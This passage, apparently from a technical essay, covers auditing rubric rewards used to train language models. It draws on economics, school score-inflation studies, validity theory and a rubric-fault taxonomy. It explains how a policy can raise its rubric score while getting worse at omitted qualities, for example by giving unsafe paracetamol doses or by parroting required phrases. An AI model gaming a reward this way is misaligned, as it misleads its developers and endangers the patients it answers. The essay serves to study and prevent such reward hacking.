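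Holmström and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best contract pays no commission. The worker is willing to do a certain amount of work without one and doesn't mind how it is divided between tasks, but the unmeasured task is essential to the result. Any commission would draw effort away from that task. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores.

A policy draws no wage and has no aversion to risk, so the denominator is of little use to a rubric designer. The numerator is more useful, because it gives a reason to weaken a reward when something valuable competes with it. To do this in GRPO, the developer has to stop training earlier or balance the rubric against something else, such as a second reward or a penalty for moving away from the original model. Halving every rubric score changes nothing, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

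Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more drastic result. They describe the world by a list of attributes that a person values and give a robot a reward that depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person but uses up a shared resource, and each attribute has a minimum. By their first theorem, if optimisation settles, every unrewarded attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute and score higher, so optimisation would not have settled. This result corresponds to the final row of the table above, where *b* is zero.

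As the table also shows, an attribute can reach its minimum without making things worse than they were at the start. The second theorem gives the condition for disaster. For every incomplete reward and any level of utility, however low, pushing the reward to its limit leaves the person at or below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for each level of utility, the set of achievable states at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition.

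"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Optimising a reward based only on revenue and engagement quality raises utility at first and then lowers it, as does optimising for any other pair. The highest possible utility is 20, with 5 of each attribute, compared with about 14 when everything goes into two of them.

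Several of these assumptions may not hold for a rubric. The theorems require a reward that always increases with the rewarded attributes, whereas a rubric total stops at 1. A policy that already meets every criterion therefore gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy, though few policies reach that point on rubrics as demanding as RubricHub's. The theorems also assume that optimisation continues to the limit, while real training runs end. They are best read as describing which way optimisation pushes, since they don't estimate how soon the damage begins.

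Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that an incomplete reward can be safe for a while. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. If the reward covers the most sensitive attributes and the robot wastes nothing, then near the starting state any change that raises the reward also raises utility. In the budget example, A is the more sensitive part when *a* is smaller than *b*. A rubric that covers whatever the current policy does worst may therefore work well at first but become a poor reward once training has fixed the weakness.

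Even a small flaw in a reward can be harmful if the policy can exploit it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that gives slight credit for an intermediate step and a large reward for the final goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can earn more, so it can get a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step and never finishing. This flaw is misplaced credit rather than an omission, but rubrics can have it too, for example when they reward a medical assistant for each clarifying question in a long conversation.

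### Gains on the rewarded test and gains elsewhere

School systems have tested these predictions on a large scale. From the 1980s, many American states and districts used scores from what testers call *high-stakes* tests to hold schools and teachers to account. According to *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), earlier work by Daniel Koretz and Laura Hamilton had convincingly shown that validity evidence gathered when stakes are low is not enough to justify using a test for accountability. One reason, based on the calculations above, is that the correlation that makes a partial test acceptable may not hold under pressure to raise scores.

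*Score inflation* is a rise in scores larger than the rise in the construct. Researchers usually detect it by comparing the rewarded test with an *audit measure*, a second measure of the same construct that nobody is trained or rewarded on.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district. The district used a commercial test, which the researchers call Test C, until 1986, then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again to 840 pupils in 36 schools. Scores were in grade equivalents, on which 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade and 0.1 is one academic month.

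In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986. Test B replaced it the next year, and the median fell to 3.7 before climbing back to about 4.3 by 1990. The published results therefore showed a recovery, but on the old Test C the median school now scored only 3.83, four months lower than in 1986. This suggests that much of the recovery was specific to Test B. It doesn't prove that children knew less mathematics than before, because preparation had probably inflated the 1986 scores too.

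The researchers gave other pupils further tests in 1990 to find out what the scores on Test B depended on.

| Test given for comparison | How it differs from the district's Test B | Mathematics score compared with Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel form of Test B | New questions, same content and format | Within one month |
| Alternate test | Same content, other formats such as open-ended questions | 7 months lower |
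| Test C | A different multiple-choice test | 7 months lower |

Open-ended questions are harder for everyone, so the researchers calibrated the alternate test in two other districts before making the comparison. The parallel form addresses another worry, that pupils simply didn't try on a test without consequences. If that were the explanation, scores on the parallel form should have dropped as well. (Pupils took it a few weeks later, so some benefit from practice could have hidden a small drop.)

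The results for reading were less consistent. Scores on Test C fell by four months between 1986 and 1990, and scores on the alternate test were three months below those on Test B. Yet pupils who took both Test B and Test C in 1990 did about equally well on the two. Reading scores on Test B had also barely risen since 1987, so there was less of a gain to explain.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that the study never named the district or the tests and that other causes, such as lax test security, could have raised the scores. The anonymity makes the study hard to check. But if pupils had seen the questions in advance, they should have done worse on the parallel form, and they did not. The gains carried over to new questions of the same design but not to tests of a different design. Similarly, a policy trained on generated rubrics may score well on new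 prompts graded with rubrics from the same generator, but that result, like the parallel-form result, does not show whether the gains carry over to a different kind of evaluation.

Kentucky's test, KIRIS, was meant to be harder to game because it followed the state's own curriculum standards. Koretz and Barron (1998), in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, examined whether its large gains reflected real learning. They compared KIRIS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples of pupils take without consequences for their schools. Fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS from 1992 to 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP (Education Week, 2008). *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites the Kentucky report among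 studies that found state gains two to six times as large as those on NAEP. It also cites Hambleton and colleagues, who found a gain of about three quarters of a standard deviation in fourth-grade reading on a state test and none on NAEP.

*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) similarly found that teachers in Kentucky credited their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge. But some later progress was probably real. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, and Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that the increase remained after a researcher adjusted for pupils left out of the national sample.

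*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared Texan pupils' gains on NAEP with their gains on the state's high-stakes test, the TAAS, measuring both in standard deviations. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, about as much as in the country as a whole, and by 0.31 to 0.49 on the TAAS. Fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend, so Texan children did learn more mathematics, but the TAAS gain was still much larger. The gap between white and black pupils was large and growing slightly on NAEP, but it was shrinking on the TAAS and by 1998 was about half the size of the NAEP gap.

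An unusual result in a smaller study had prompted this statewide comparison. In 1997, Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils took the TAAS. Among individual pupils, TAAS mathematics scores correlated at 0.46 with scores on an open-ended mathematics test. Averaging scores by school normally strengthens such correlations, and the correlations among the three added tests rose from about 0.55 to between 0.71 and 0.88. But the correlation between TAAS mathematics and the open-ended mathematics test fell to 0.02. The sample was small and came from one part of the state, and the researchers were reluctant to generalise from it.

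A possible explanation is that schools differed in how intensively they prepared pupils for the TAAS, while pupils within a school had much the same preparation. If so, scores could still separate stronger from weaker pupils within a school, but not good schools from bad ones. Similarly, a rubric's scores might match experts' judgements of which of one policy's responses are better and still be wrong about whether training improved the policy.

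### Learning, reallocation and coaching

A higher score can come from more learning, from a shift of attention towards what the test covers, or from tricks that work only on the test. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, separate these by comparing two weights for each element of performance. The *test weight* is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes, or in symbols

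$$\lambda_i = \frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial \pi_i}$$

where ζ is the score and πᵢ is performance on element *i*. The *inference weight* is how much the element matters to the conclusion people want to draw. It is usually vague, and no formula supplies it. A rubric omission has a test weight of zero, or nearly zero, and a substantial inference weight.

*Reallocation* means moving time and effort from elements with low test weights to those with high ones. A teacher who drops an untested topic to spend longer on a tested one is reallocating. This does no harm if the dropped topic was unimportant, but otherwise it inflates the total score, even though pupils really have improved at everything the test measures. *Coaching* means concentrating on details of the test that don't matter to the conclusion drawn from the score. Koretz and Béguin cite a preparation book for a Massachusetts test which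 advises pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually have whole-number answers. A pupil can then get the question right without being able to use the theorem.

Optimising against a rubric encourages both reallocation and coaching. A policy has reallocated if it names more people who should avoid ibuprofen, which the rubric scores, but becomes less careful about doses, which the rubric omits. A policy that puts "dependent rubor" into every answer about a red foot, whether or not it explains the term, behaves like a coached pupil. An auditor checking individual criteria may detect coaching by reading the responses closely, because meeting a criterion no longer shows what its author intended. The same check won't reveal reallocation, because every verdict can be correct and every criterion can still measure what it was meant to, while the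 loss is entirely in things the rubric doesn't mention.

Koretz and Béguin quote a teacher on how scoring rubrics affect lessons: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

Making every item relevant doesn't prevent reallocation. Koretz points out in Education Week (2008) that neglecting other important material is enough to inflate scores, even when the tested content is well chosen, and that some of the most serious cases on record came from KIRIS, a standards-based test. *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (Koretz, 2005) therefore recommends further steps, including using multiple measures of achievement and renewing the role of professional judgement.

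### Audit items inside the test

Separate audit tests such as NAEP have practical drawbacks. NAEP covers only a few grades and not every year, pupils may not try as hard on it, and its rules about who is excused can differ from the state test's. Koretz and Béguin propose putting the audit inside the rewarded test. *Content audit items* cover important material that the regular questions leave out. *Style audit items* cover the same material as the regular questions but present it differently. For Pythagoras's theorem, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues suggest a question that allows a calculator and has an answer that is not a whole number. If pupils improve on the regular questions but not on the audit items, the scores may be inflated.

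Audit items included from the first year share a scale with the regular questions, which makes later comparisons simple. But the designers don't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers may come to recognise the audit items too. If the designers wait a few years, they can target known test-preparation habits, but they will have no uninflated starting point and may underestimate the total inflation.

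Koretz, Jennings and colleagues ran the first three trials on New York's mathematics tests, where inflation was already well documented. The average score on the eighth-grade test had risen nearly seven times as much in three years as the state's NAEP score had in four. Because regular and audit items might simply differ in difficulty, the researchers tested for inflation by checking whether the difference in performance between them was larger for pupils whose schools had the most to gain from preparing them, such as those who had just missed the proficiency mark the year before. It was larger in many of the trials, but a number of others showed no effect. The samples of audit items were small, with no more than four per form in one of the studies, so the null results may reflect weak tests.

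An auditor of rubric rewards has some advantages over a school tester. A policy doesn't perform worse because a score has no consequences, as students may. If the developer has kept responses from before training, the auditor can write new criteria afterwards and apply them to both old and new responses. This provides a baseline, which schools lack when they add audit items late. The policy also isn't trained directly on criteria left out of its reward, but developers can still turn the audit into another target if they repeatedly use its scores to choose between training runs.

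### When two tests may fairly disagree

States can reasonably reply to all these comparisons that two tests can differ in content, so a state that teaches its own curriculum well might make little progress on a national test that covers different material. Klein and colleagues quote the measurement researcher Robert Linn, who warned that diverging trends do "not prove that NAEP is right". A panel convened by NAEP's governing board went further, arguing that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, and that disagreements matter only when differences between the tests can't explain them.

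Koretz and Béguin answer that the panel confused the test with its target. If the public wants to know whether children can do mathematics, a gain that disappears when the question format changes is a problem, even though the change in format fully explains it. Differences in content are a better defence, but only if the state doesn't claim to teach the content its test omits. Klein and colleagues doubt that reading and mathematics in Texas could differ so much from the same subjects elsewhere.

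The 1991 study is the hardest to explain with this reply. Its alternate test followed the district's own test and curriculum and differed mainly in format, yet pupils scored seven months lower on it in mathematics. The comparisons with NAEP are more open to dispute, because Klein and colleagues did not determine exactly how NAEP and the TAAS differed in content.

The same dispute can arise over a rubric. A policy might improve on a rubric for answering clinicians but show no gain on an audit written with patients in mind. The policy may have learned what its developer wanted, but if the developer also wanted clear answers for patients, the rubric score is inflated. The developer should decide which goal applies before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to dismiss an unwelcome audit as a test of something else.

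## Defining the target and checking the criteria against it

To audit a rubric, the auditor first decides what its score should mean and defines that construct. The auditor then lists the construct's parts, matches each part to the criteria that cover it, and asks experts what is still missing. None of this requires a trained policy or a grader, so it can be done while the rubric is still easy to change.

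### Stating the claim the score has to support

Michael Kane's approach to validity starts with a written statement of what people want to conclude from a score and how they plan to use it, which Kane calls an *interpretation/use argument*. It divides the reasoning into a chain of inferences, usually scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision, and each rests on checkable assumptions. The conclusion depends on every inference, so strong evidence for one can't make up for the failure of another.

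The claim "This reward measures the quality of medical answers" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify whose questions the answers address or what a difference in reward means. A more precise claim for training would be that when the policy gives several answers to a patient's question, the answer with the higher reward is better for that patient. This claim covers only answers to the same prompt because GRPO learns only from differences within a prompt.

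| Link | The inference | What has to be true | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | From an answer to its rubric total | The grader applies each criterion correctly | The grader overlooks an 8-gram dose that a criterion penalises |
| Generalisation | From this total to the total the answer would usually get | Another competent grader would give about the same total | Two graders interpret "gives a daily maximum" differently |
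| Extrapolation | From the usual total to the quality of the answer | Answers that score higher are better overall, including in ways the rubric doesn't check | No criterion covers whether the dose is safe |
| Decision | From the quality of these answers to a change in the policy | Making high-scoring answers more likely improves later answers | The policy raises its score by getting worse at something the rubric omits |

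Grader errors break the scoring link, while rubric omissions mainly break the extrapolation link. Evidence that a grader is accurate and consistent therefore supports the first two links but not the third, extrapolation.

Comparing models requires a different claim: "Of two models that never trained on this rubric, the one with the higher average score gives better medical answers." Generalisation now has to extend to new prompts, but extrapolation is easier to defend, because a rubric that scores only topic coverage can still rank such models correctly. These invented figures show which link breaks once a model trains on the rubric:

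| Model | Average rubric score | Answers with an unsafe dose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 6% |
| B | 0.70 | 4% |
| C | 0.80 | 2% |
| A, after training on the rubric | 0.90 | 8% |

The rubric ranks the three original models correctly. After training on the rubric, model A has the highest score but also the largest number of unsafe doses. The scoring and generalisation links may still hold, since the grader may be as accurate as before and the scores may hold up on new prompts. Extrapolation fails because coverage was associated with safe doses only among models that had not trained on the rubric. The rubric was valid for comparing the original models, but it is not valid as a reward or for comparing the trained model with the others. An argument for using a rubric in training therefore needs evidence from answers that a policy produces after training on it.

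### Can validity depend on how people use a score?

Some measurement theorists would not accept that a rubric can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Messick argued for a single, broad concept of validity that includes the values behind a score's meaning and the social consequences of using it. The psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues objected in 2004 that this mixes up separate questions. Under their narrower definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. That definition does not settle whether anyone should use the test.

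By this definition, the rubric in the table always measured topic coverage rather than the quality of medical answers. It ranked the three models correctly when coverage happened to go with safe doses. The definition also suggests a direct check for omissions. Changing the dose in the short answer about the two medicines from 4 grams to 8 makes the answer dangerous but leaves its score at 0.85, so the safety of the dose has no effect on the score.

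Defenders of the broad view can reply that the quality of a medical answer, unlike temperature, doesn't exist independently of what people care about. How much brevity should count against completeness depends partly on what patients need, so defining the construct requires value judgments. Borsboom's definition also doesn't settle how much an omission matters, because that depends on how the rubric is used. A rubric with no criterion for tone may be acceptable for choosing a model to summarise laboratory results but not for training one to talk to frightened patients.

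An auditor can use both views. Messick had already distinguished in 1975 between whether a test measures a characteristic well and whether people should use it for a given purpose. Borsboom's definition is more helpful for identifying what a rubric omits, and the broader view is more helpful for deciding whether the omission rules out a particular use.

### Defining the construct before choosing the tasks

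*The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* (Messick, 1992) contrasts *task-driven* with *construct-driven* assessment. A task-driven author starts with a task, such as a realistic question from a patient, then works out how to score the answers. A construct-driven author starts with the qualities to be measured, then chooses tasks that call for them and criteria that score them.

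People and models that write a separate rubric for each prompt tend to work in the task-driven way. Given the question about back pain, they readily think of criteria about ibuprofen and stomach ulcers. They are less likely to think that an answer should admit uncertainty or be short enough to use, although both qualities matter for thousands of other medical questions. A task-driven author has to remember these qualities every time, whereas a construct-driven author can write them down once and decide for each prompt whether they apply. But a general definition of a good medical answer would not include the fact that ibuprofen can harm people with stomach ulcers, so a developer needs both a shared list of qualities and criteria specific to the prompt.

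The definition also has to be written down and specific enough to compare with the criteria. Lane (1999) points out that how far an assessment's results generalise to the wider construct depends on whether the assessment's content is as broad as the construct's definition.

This comparison is still needed when the tasks are realistic. Messick argues that calling an assessment "authentic" implies that it leaves out nothing important, that calling it "direct" implies that nothing irrelevant affects the scores, and that both claims need evidence. Similarly, if doctors wrote a rubric for real patients' questions, there is good reason to expect broad coverage, but an auditor still has to check.

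The definition also depends on whether the score is meant to judge an answer or the model's ability. Messick (1994), in *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity*, draws this distinction for assessments of people. If a model guesses that the maximum is 4 grams, its answer is as safe as one from a model that knew, and both can receive the same reward. In an evaluation, a lucky guess is misleading because the model may guess wrong for the next patient.

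For an evaluation, the definition of the target should also list the situations a competent model can handle, such as questions about children, pregnancy or kidney disease. If the prompts are only about healthy adults, the evaluation underrepresents medical competence even if every rubric is complete.

### Drawing a coverage table

For the question about the two medicines, the definition might be "A good answer lets an adult with a sore back decide safely whether to take ibuprofen and paracetamol together, how much of each to take, and when to get help." An auditor can split this definition into parts and match them to the criteria in a *coverage table*. Test developers use a similar document, often called a blueprint or table of specifications, to plan an examination.

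The auditor should fill in the first two columns below before looking at the rubric. An auditor who reads the rubric first may easily decide that the important parts are the ones the criteria happen to cover.

| Part of a good answer | Importance | Criterion that covers it | Share of weight | What an answer could get wrong without losing points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says whether the two medicines are safe together | High | Says that most adults can take them together | 30% | Could add a false reason |
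| Says how much of each to take | High | Gives a daily maximum for paracetamol | 25% | Could give no dose for ibuprofen |
| Gives only safe doses | High | None | 0% | Could give 8 grams as the paracetamol maximum |
| Warns people who should avoid either medicine | High | Names a group who should avoid ibuprofen | 20% | Could leave out liver disease, which matters for paracetamol |
| Says when to get help | Medium | Says when to see a doctor about the pain | 15% | Could leave out what to do after taking too much |
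| Warns that some cold remedies also contain paracetamol | Medium | None | 0% | Could let the patient take a double dose by accident |
| Is short and clear enough to act on | Medium | None | 0% | Could run to 400 words |
| Explains how to take the medicines | Low | Advises taking ibuprofen with food | 10% | Could leave out the gap between doses |

Besides the missing check on doses, the table shows a less obvious omission. The rubric never requires a dose for ibuprofen, even though the patient asked how much to take. An auditor who only looked for empty rows would miss this, because the row has a criterion and 25% of the weight. The last column prevents that mistake, because the auditor must fill it in by imagining a bad answer that still meets the criterion.

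How finely to divide the rows is a matter of judgement. A single "accuracy" row would look covered once one criterion tested one fact, but a row for every possible error would make the table endless. A reasonable rule is to split a row when an answer could do well on one half and badly on the other, and the difference would matter to the patient. That is why giving a dose and giving a safe dose are separate rows here.

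Nobody can draw such a table by hand for 100,000 prompts, but a developer can draw full tables for a sample. For the rest, the developer can have a model tag each criterion with the part of the construct it covers, then add up the weights for each part. The count of presence and absence criteria by Mahmoud and colleagues is a simple table of this kind. Totals across a dataset can reveal a quality that almost no rubric covers, but they can also hide gaps in individual rubrics. For example, if rubrics for questions about chest pain put a lot of weight on safety, the total for safety can look adequate even when rubrics for questions about paracetamol omit it.

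### Asking experts what is missing

An auditor without medical training might not know that cold remedies can contain paracetamol, so experts should help to fill in the rows before they see the rubric. Each expert receives the question and the construct's definition, and works alone to list what a good answer must contain and must avoid. It also helps to ask for the most harmful mistake a plausible answer could make, because people find it easier to list contents than errors. The auditor then combines the lists and looks for requirements that no criterion covers.

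Two independent lists also give a rough estimate of how many requirements both experts missed. Suppose one doctor lists 10 requirements and another lists 8, with 6 in common. The second doctor found 6 of the first doctor's 10, or 60%. If the second doctor also found 60% of all the requirements, there are about 13 in total. The two lists together contain 12, so both doctors missed about one. Ecologists use the same method to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. For a rubric, the estimate is probably too low, because doctors with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

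Only after this should the experts rate the existing criteria. C. H. Lawshe, an American industrial psychologist, proposed a simple statistic for such ratings in 1975. Each expert says whether an item is essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If *n* of *N* experts call it essential, its *content validity ratio* is

$$\mathrm{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if every expert calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if none do. If nine out of ten do, it is (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. A ratio of 0.8 from ten experts is stronger evidence than a ratio of 1 from three, because it is less likely to arise by chance. If each expert had an even chance of calling an item essential, nine or more out of ten would do so only about 1% of the time, but three out of three would do so 12.5% of the time.

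Lawshe's ratio can't detect an omission, because experts rate only the items already in the rubric. A rubric with only one criterion has a perfect average if every expert calls that criterion essential. Deleting criteria with low ratios raises a rubric's average while making the rubric narrower. The ratio is useful for finding criteria that don't belong, such as a required phrase or heading.

Consensus can also remove good criteria. Suppose only one of ten experts, a pharmacist, mentions that ibuprofen can interfere with some blood pressure tablets. If the other nine don't consider this warning essential, the ratio is −0.8, and a strict cut-off would remove it. The auditor should let the pharmacist explain the point and then ask everyone to rate it again.

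HealthBench uses criteria that individual physicians wrote for particular conversations. OpenAI also released a smaller version built around 34 important aspects of behaviour, which it validated by agreement among physicians. This agreement increases confidence in those 34 aspects but, like Lawshe's ratio, provides no evidence about aspects that nobody proposed.

### What experts found missing from an essay scorer

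Educational testers have more experience comparing a scoring system with a construct. E-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), calculates features of a student's essay and combines them to predict the score human raters would give. *What Automated Analyses of Corpora Can Tell Us About Students' Writing Skills* (Deane and Quinlan, 2010) includes a diagram adapted from a 2009 evaluation of e-rater's construct coverage by Quinlan, Higgins and Wolff. The diagram divides the score into features and the smaller measurements behind them. The features cover grammar, usage, mechanics, style, organisation, development, word complexity, and vocabulary specific to the essay question.

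Deane and Quinlan also describe six traits that teachers use to judge writing: ideas, organisation, voice, word choice, sentence fluency and conventions. E-rater has features for conventions, organisation and word choice. Its only check on ideas is whether an essay's words resemble those of other essays on the topic. On its website, ETS describes the program's content analysis as "based on vocabulary measures". E-rater has no separate feature for voice. Deane and Quinlan acknowledge that the program may not capture ideas or voice.

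Even so, e-rater predicts a human rater's score about as well as another human rater's score does. Deane and Quinlan explain that e-rater's validity depends on strong correlations between different aspects of writing quality, since students who write fluently and correctly also tend to have better ideas. Relying on these correlations is acceptable for scoring essays by students who are trying to write well, but it would be a weak basis for a reward.

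Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007), in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, let experts change e-rater's weights. Two committees of five writing experts divided 100 points among the program's five dimensions for two essay questions from an online NAEP study of eighth-graders. E-rater's own weights came from a regression on human scores, except the weight for length, which was fixed at 30%. Both committees chose initial weights, learned how e-rater measured each dimension, and then chose final weights. Committee 1 also saw e-rater's weights before choosing its final ones. The table gives the weights for the first essay.

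| Dimension | Committee 1, initial → final | Committee 2, initial → final | E-rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 13 → 25 | 16 → 23 | 43 |
| Organisation and development | 37 → 24 | 36 → 29 | 14 |
| Topic vocabulary | 28 → 19 | 35 → 40 | 6 |
| Word complexity | 11 → 13 | 9 → 6 | 8 |
| Essay length | 11 → 19 | 4 → 2 | 30 |

The two committees started with similar weights. Across both essays, they gave 63 to 71 points to organisation and topic, while e-rater gave these 20 or 21. Committee 1 then moved towards e-rater's weights on topic and length, while committee 2, which hadn't seen them, moved away from them. Two committees provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that showing experts an existing scoring scheme changes their judgement, which is a reason to collect their lists before showing them one. The committees' weights are also averages, and individual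 members of committee 2 gave organisation anywhere from 0 to 50 points.

The experts' comments showed more about what e-rater omitted than their weights did. They said e-rater took almost no account of style, meaning personal voice or figurative language, and none of whether the writing suited its audience. They also objected that it recognised only one form of organisation, the five-paragraph essay. The rubric for NAEP's human raters omitted some of these qualities too. Changing the weights couldn't fix these omissions in e-rater, because a weight can't reward a quality that no feature measures. Some experts gave extra weight to features they found less objectionable, to reduce the influence of those they disliked most, so their weights did not always reflect what they considered important.

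The study also found that a feature's weight can be a poor guide to its influence. The version with committee 1's weights gave length 19 points instead of 30, but on the first essay its scores correlated more strongly with length (0.87) than the scores from e-rater's own weights did (0.81). The committee had put more weight on the organisation features, which mostly duplicated length. Similarly, a coverage table might show no weight on length for a rubric that still favours longer answers.

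E-rater's scores correlated less with a human rater's when it used the expert weights from committee 2 instead of its own (0.59 versus 0.67 on the first essay, and 0.68 versus 0.72 on the second). This doesn't show that the committee was wrong, since the human raters were using a rubric that its members considered incomplete. Ben-Simon and Bennett also suggest that raters working quickly may focus on grammatical errors because they are easy to spot. They recommend that experts start from statistical weights and adjust them only somewhat. That is sensible for predicting human scores but riskier for a reward, because statistical weighting emphasises whatever predicts quality in existing essays.

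Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, recommend that experts review the features and weights of traditional scoring programs. A prompted language model has no list of features to review, because its developers never explicitly chose any. The paper calls for other evidence instead, including records of how people chose the prompt, expert reviews of responses at every score level, and checks on whether the model's explanations fit the construct.

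Rubrics restore part of what experts used to review, because anyone can read the criteria and put them in a coverage table. But the table lists only the criteria the grader was given, and other things may influence its verdicts. The table is even less informative when the grader is given the whole rubric and returns one overall rating, as in the best method of Gunjal and colleagues, because the weight of each criterion then depends on the grader.

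### How often rubrics omit what the prompt requires

For *RIFT*, a taxonomy of rubric faults, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) had experts examine rubrics directly instead of inferring their quality from how well judges or trained policies performed. The rubrics came from five collections. Two contain rubrics that experts wrote or curated for following complex instructions and for research reports. The other three are synthetic and include OpenRubrics and the failure-based checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues.

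Three experts wrote free-form criticisms of 25 rubrics, and GPT-5.2 turned these into a draft list of faults. Over three more rounds, the experts labelled new rubrics, noted problems the list did not cover, and revised it, until they found no new kinds of fault. By then they had examined 85 rubrics and settled on eight faults.

| Fault | What it means | Human rubrics | Synthetic rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
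| Subjective | Uses terms such as "clear" without saying what counts | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | Combines several requirements in one criterion without a rule for partial credit | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | Requires a check on facts without giving an answer key or a procedure | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Scores the wrong task or adds needlessly strict demands | 63.2% | 20.0% |
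| **Missing criteria** | **Has no criterion for something the prompt requires** | **47.4%** | **36.7%** |
| Hackable | Lets a poor response score highly by adding more of something, such as bullet points | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Low signal | Gives similar scores to responses of very different quality | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Redundant | Scores the same requirement more than once | 26.3% | 23.3% |

Qi and colleagues don't say how many rubrics these percentages are based on, but the percentages are all consistent with 19 human and 30 synthetic rubrics. That would be almost all of a separate test set of 50, with ten from each collection. If so, 9 of the 19 human rubrics and 11 of the 30 synthetic ones had missing criteria. If two fewer human rubrics had missing criteria, the rates would be about the same, so the figures suggest that omissions are common in both groups but don't show that people omit more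 than models do.

The experts agreed fairly well on which rubrics had missing criteria. Pairs of experts gave the same label 86.7% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.69. Qi and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.64 across all eight faults. These figures seem to rest on a small sample. Every agreement rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which is what three pairs of experts would produce on the ten rubrics of the final round.

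To find missing criteria, the experts listed the prompt's core requirements and checked whether the rubric had a criterion for each one. These could include specific content, explicit prohibitions, format, and qualities essential to the type of task, such as working code. In one of the taxonomy's examples, a prompt asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric scores only tone, grammar and spelling.

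This procedure probably undercounts omissions in the wider sense, because it covers only what the prompt implies. It should catch the missing ibuprofen dose, since the patient asked how much to take, but it may miss the warning about cold remedies, which depends on medical knowledge that isn't in the question. The label also doesn't apply when a rubric mentions a requirement vaguely or gives it almost no weight. Because the label is binary, a rubric that omits one requirement counts the same as one that omits five.

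Qi and colleagues could also compare the faults with human preferences on two of the synthetic collections. Judges using rubrics with more faults were slightly more likely to disagree with people about which response was better (a correlation of 0.16). This supports the taxonomy as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of missing criteria.

Qi and colleagues then tested whether software could find the faults automatically. They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the faulty rubrics and raises few false alarms. For missing criteria, the results were:

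| Detector | F1 for missing criteria |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one run | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2, majority of five runs | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, one run | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, majority of five runs | 0.48 |
| Agreement among four models using the rubric | 0.59 |
| Agreement of three weaker models with GPT-5.2 | 0.58 |
| Variation in the rubric's scores across four responses | 0.57 |

About 40% of the test rubrics had missing criteria, so a detector that flagged every rubric would score about 0.57. Only GPT-5.2 did clearly better. Newer models may improve on it, but given these results, a flag is best treated as a reason for an expert to check the rubric. The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that nothing is missing.

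The three statistical signals in the last rows did little or no better than flagging everything, even though Qi and colleagues used the test set itself to choose the best cut-off for each. These poor results make sense, because several models can apply a rubric identically, and its scores can vary widely between responses, even when no criterion covers the dose.

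## What reliability, item statistics and agreement can show

Developers usually report how consistent a rubric's criteria are, how each criterion performs, and how closely the grader agrees with people. These statistics can expose an error-prone grader or a badly worded criterion. But they normally come from verdicts on criteria already in the rubric, so they barely change when the rubric omits something, and a developer who tries to improve them can make the omission worse.

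### A more consistent rubric can be a worse one

The usual statistic for consistency across criteria is *coefficient alpha*. If a rubric has *k* criteria with equal variances, and two criteria correlate at $\bar r$ on average, then

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Cronbach showed in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests* (1951) that alpha estimates the correlation between two random samples of items from a universe of items like those in the test. For a rubric, it estimates how strongly total scores would correlate with those from a second rubric of the same kind. If the first rubric never checks for safe doses, the hypothetical second one doesn't either, so the omission doesn't lower alpha.

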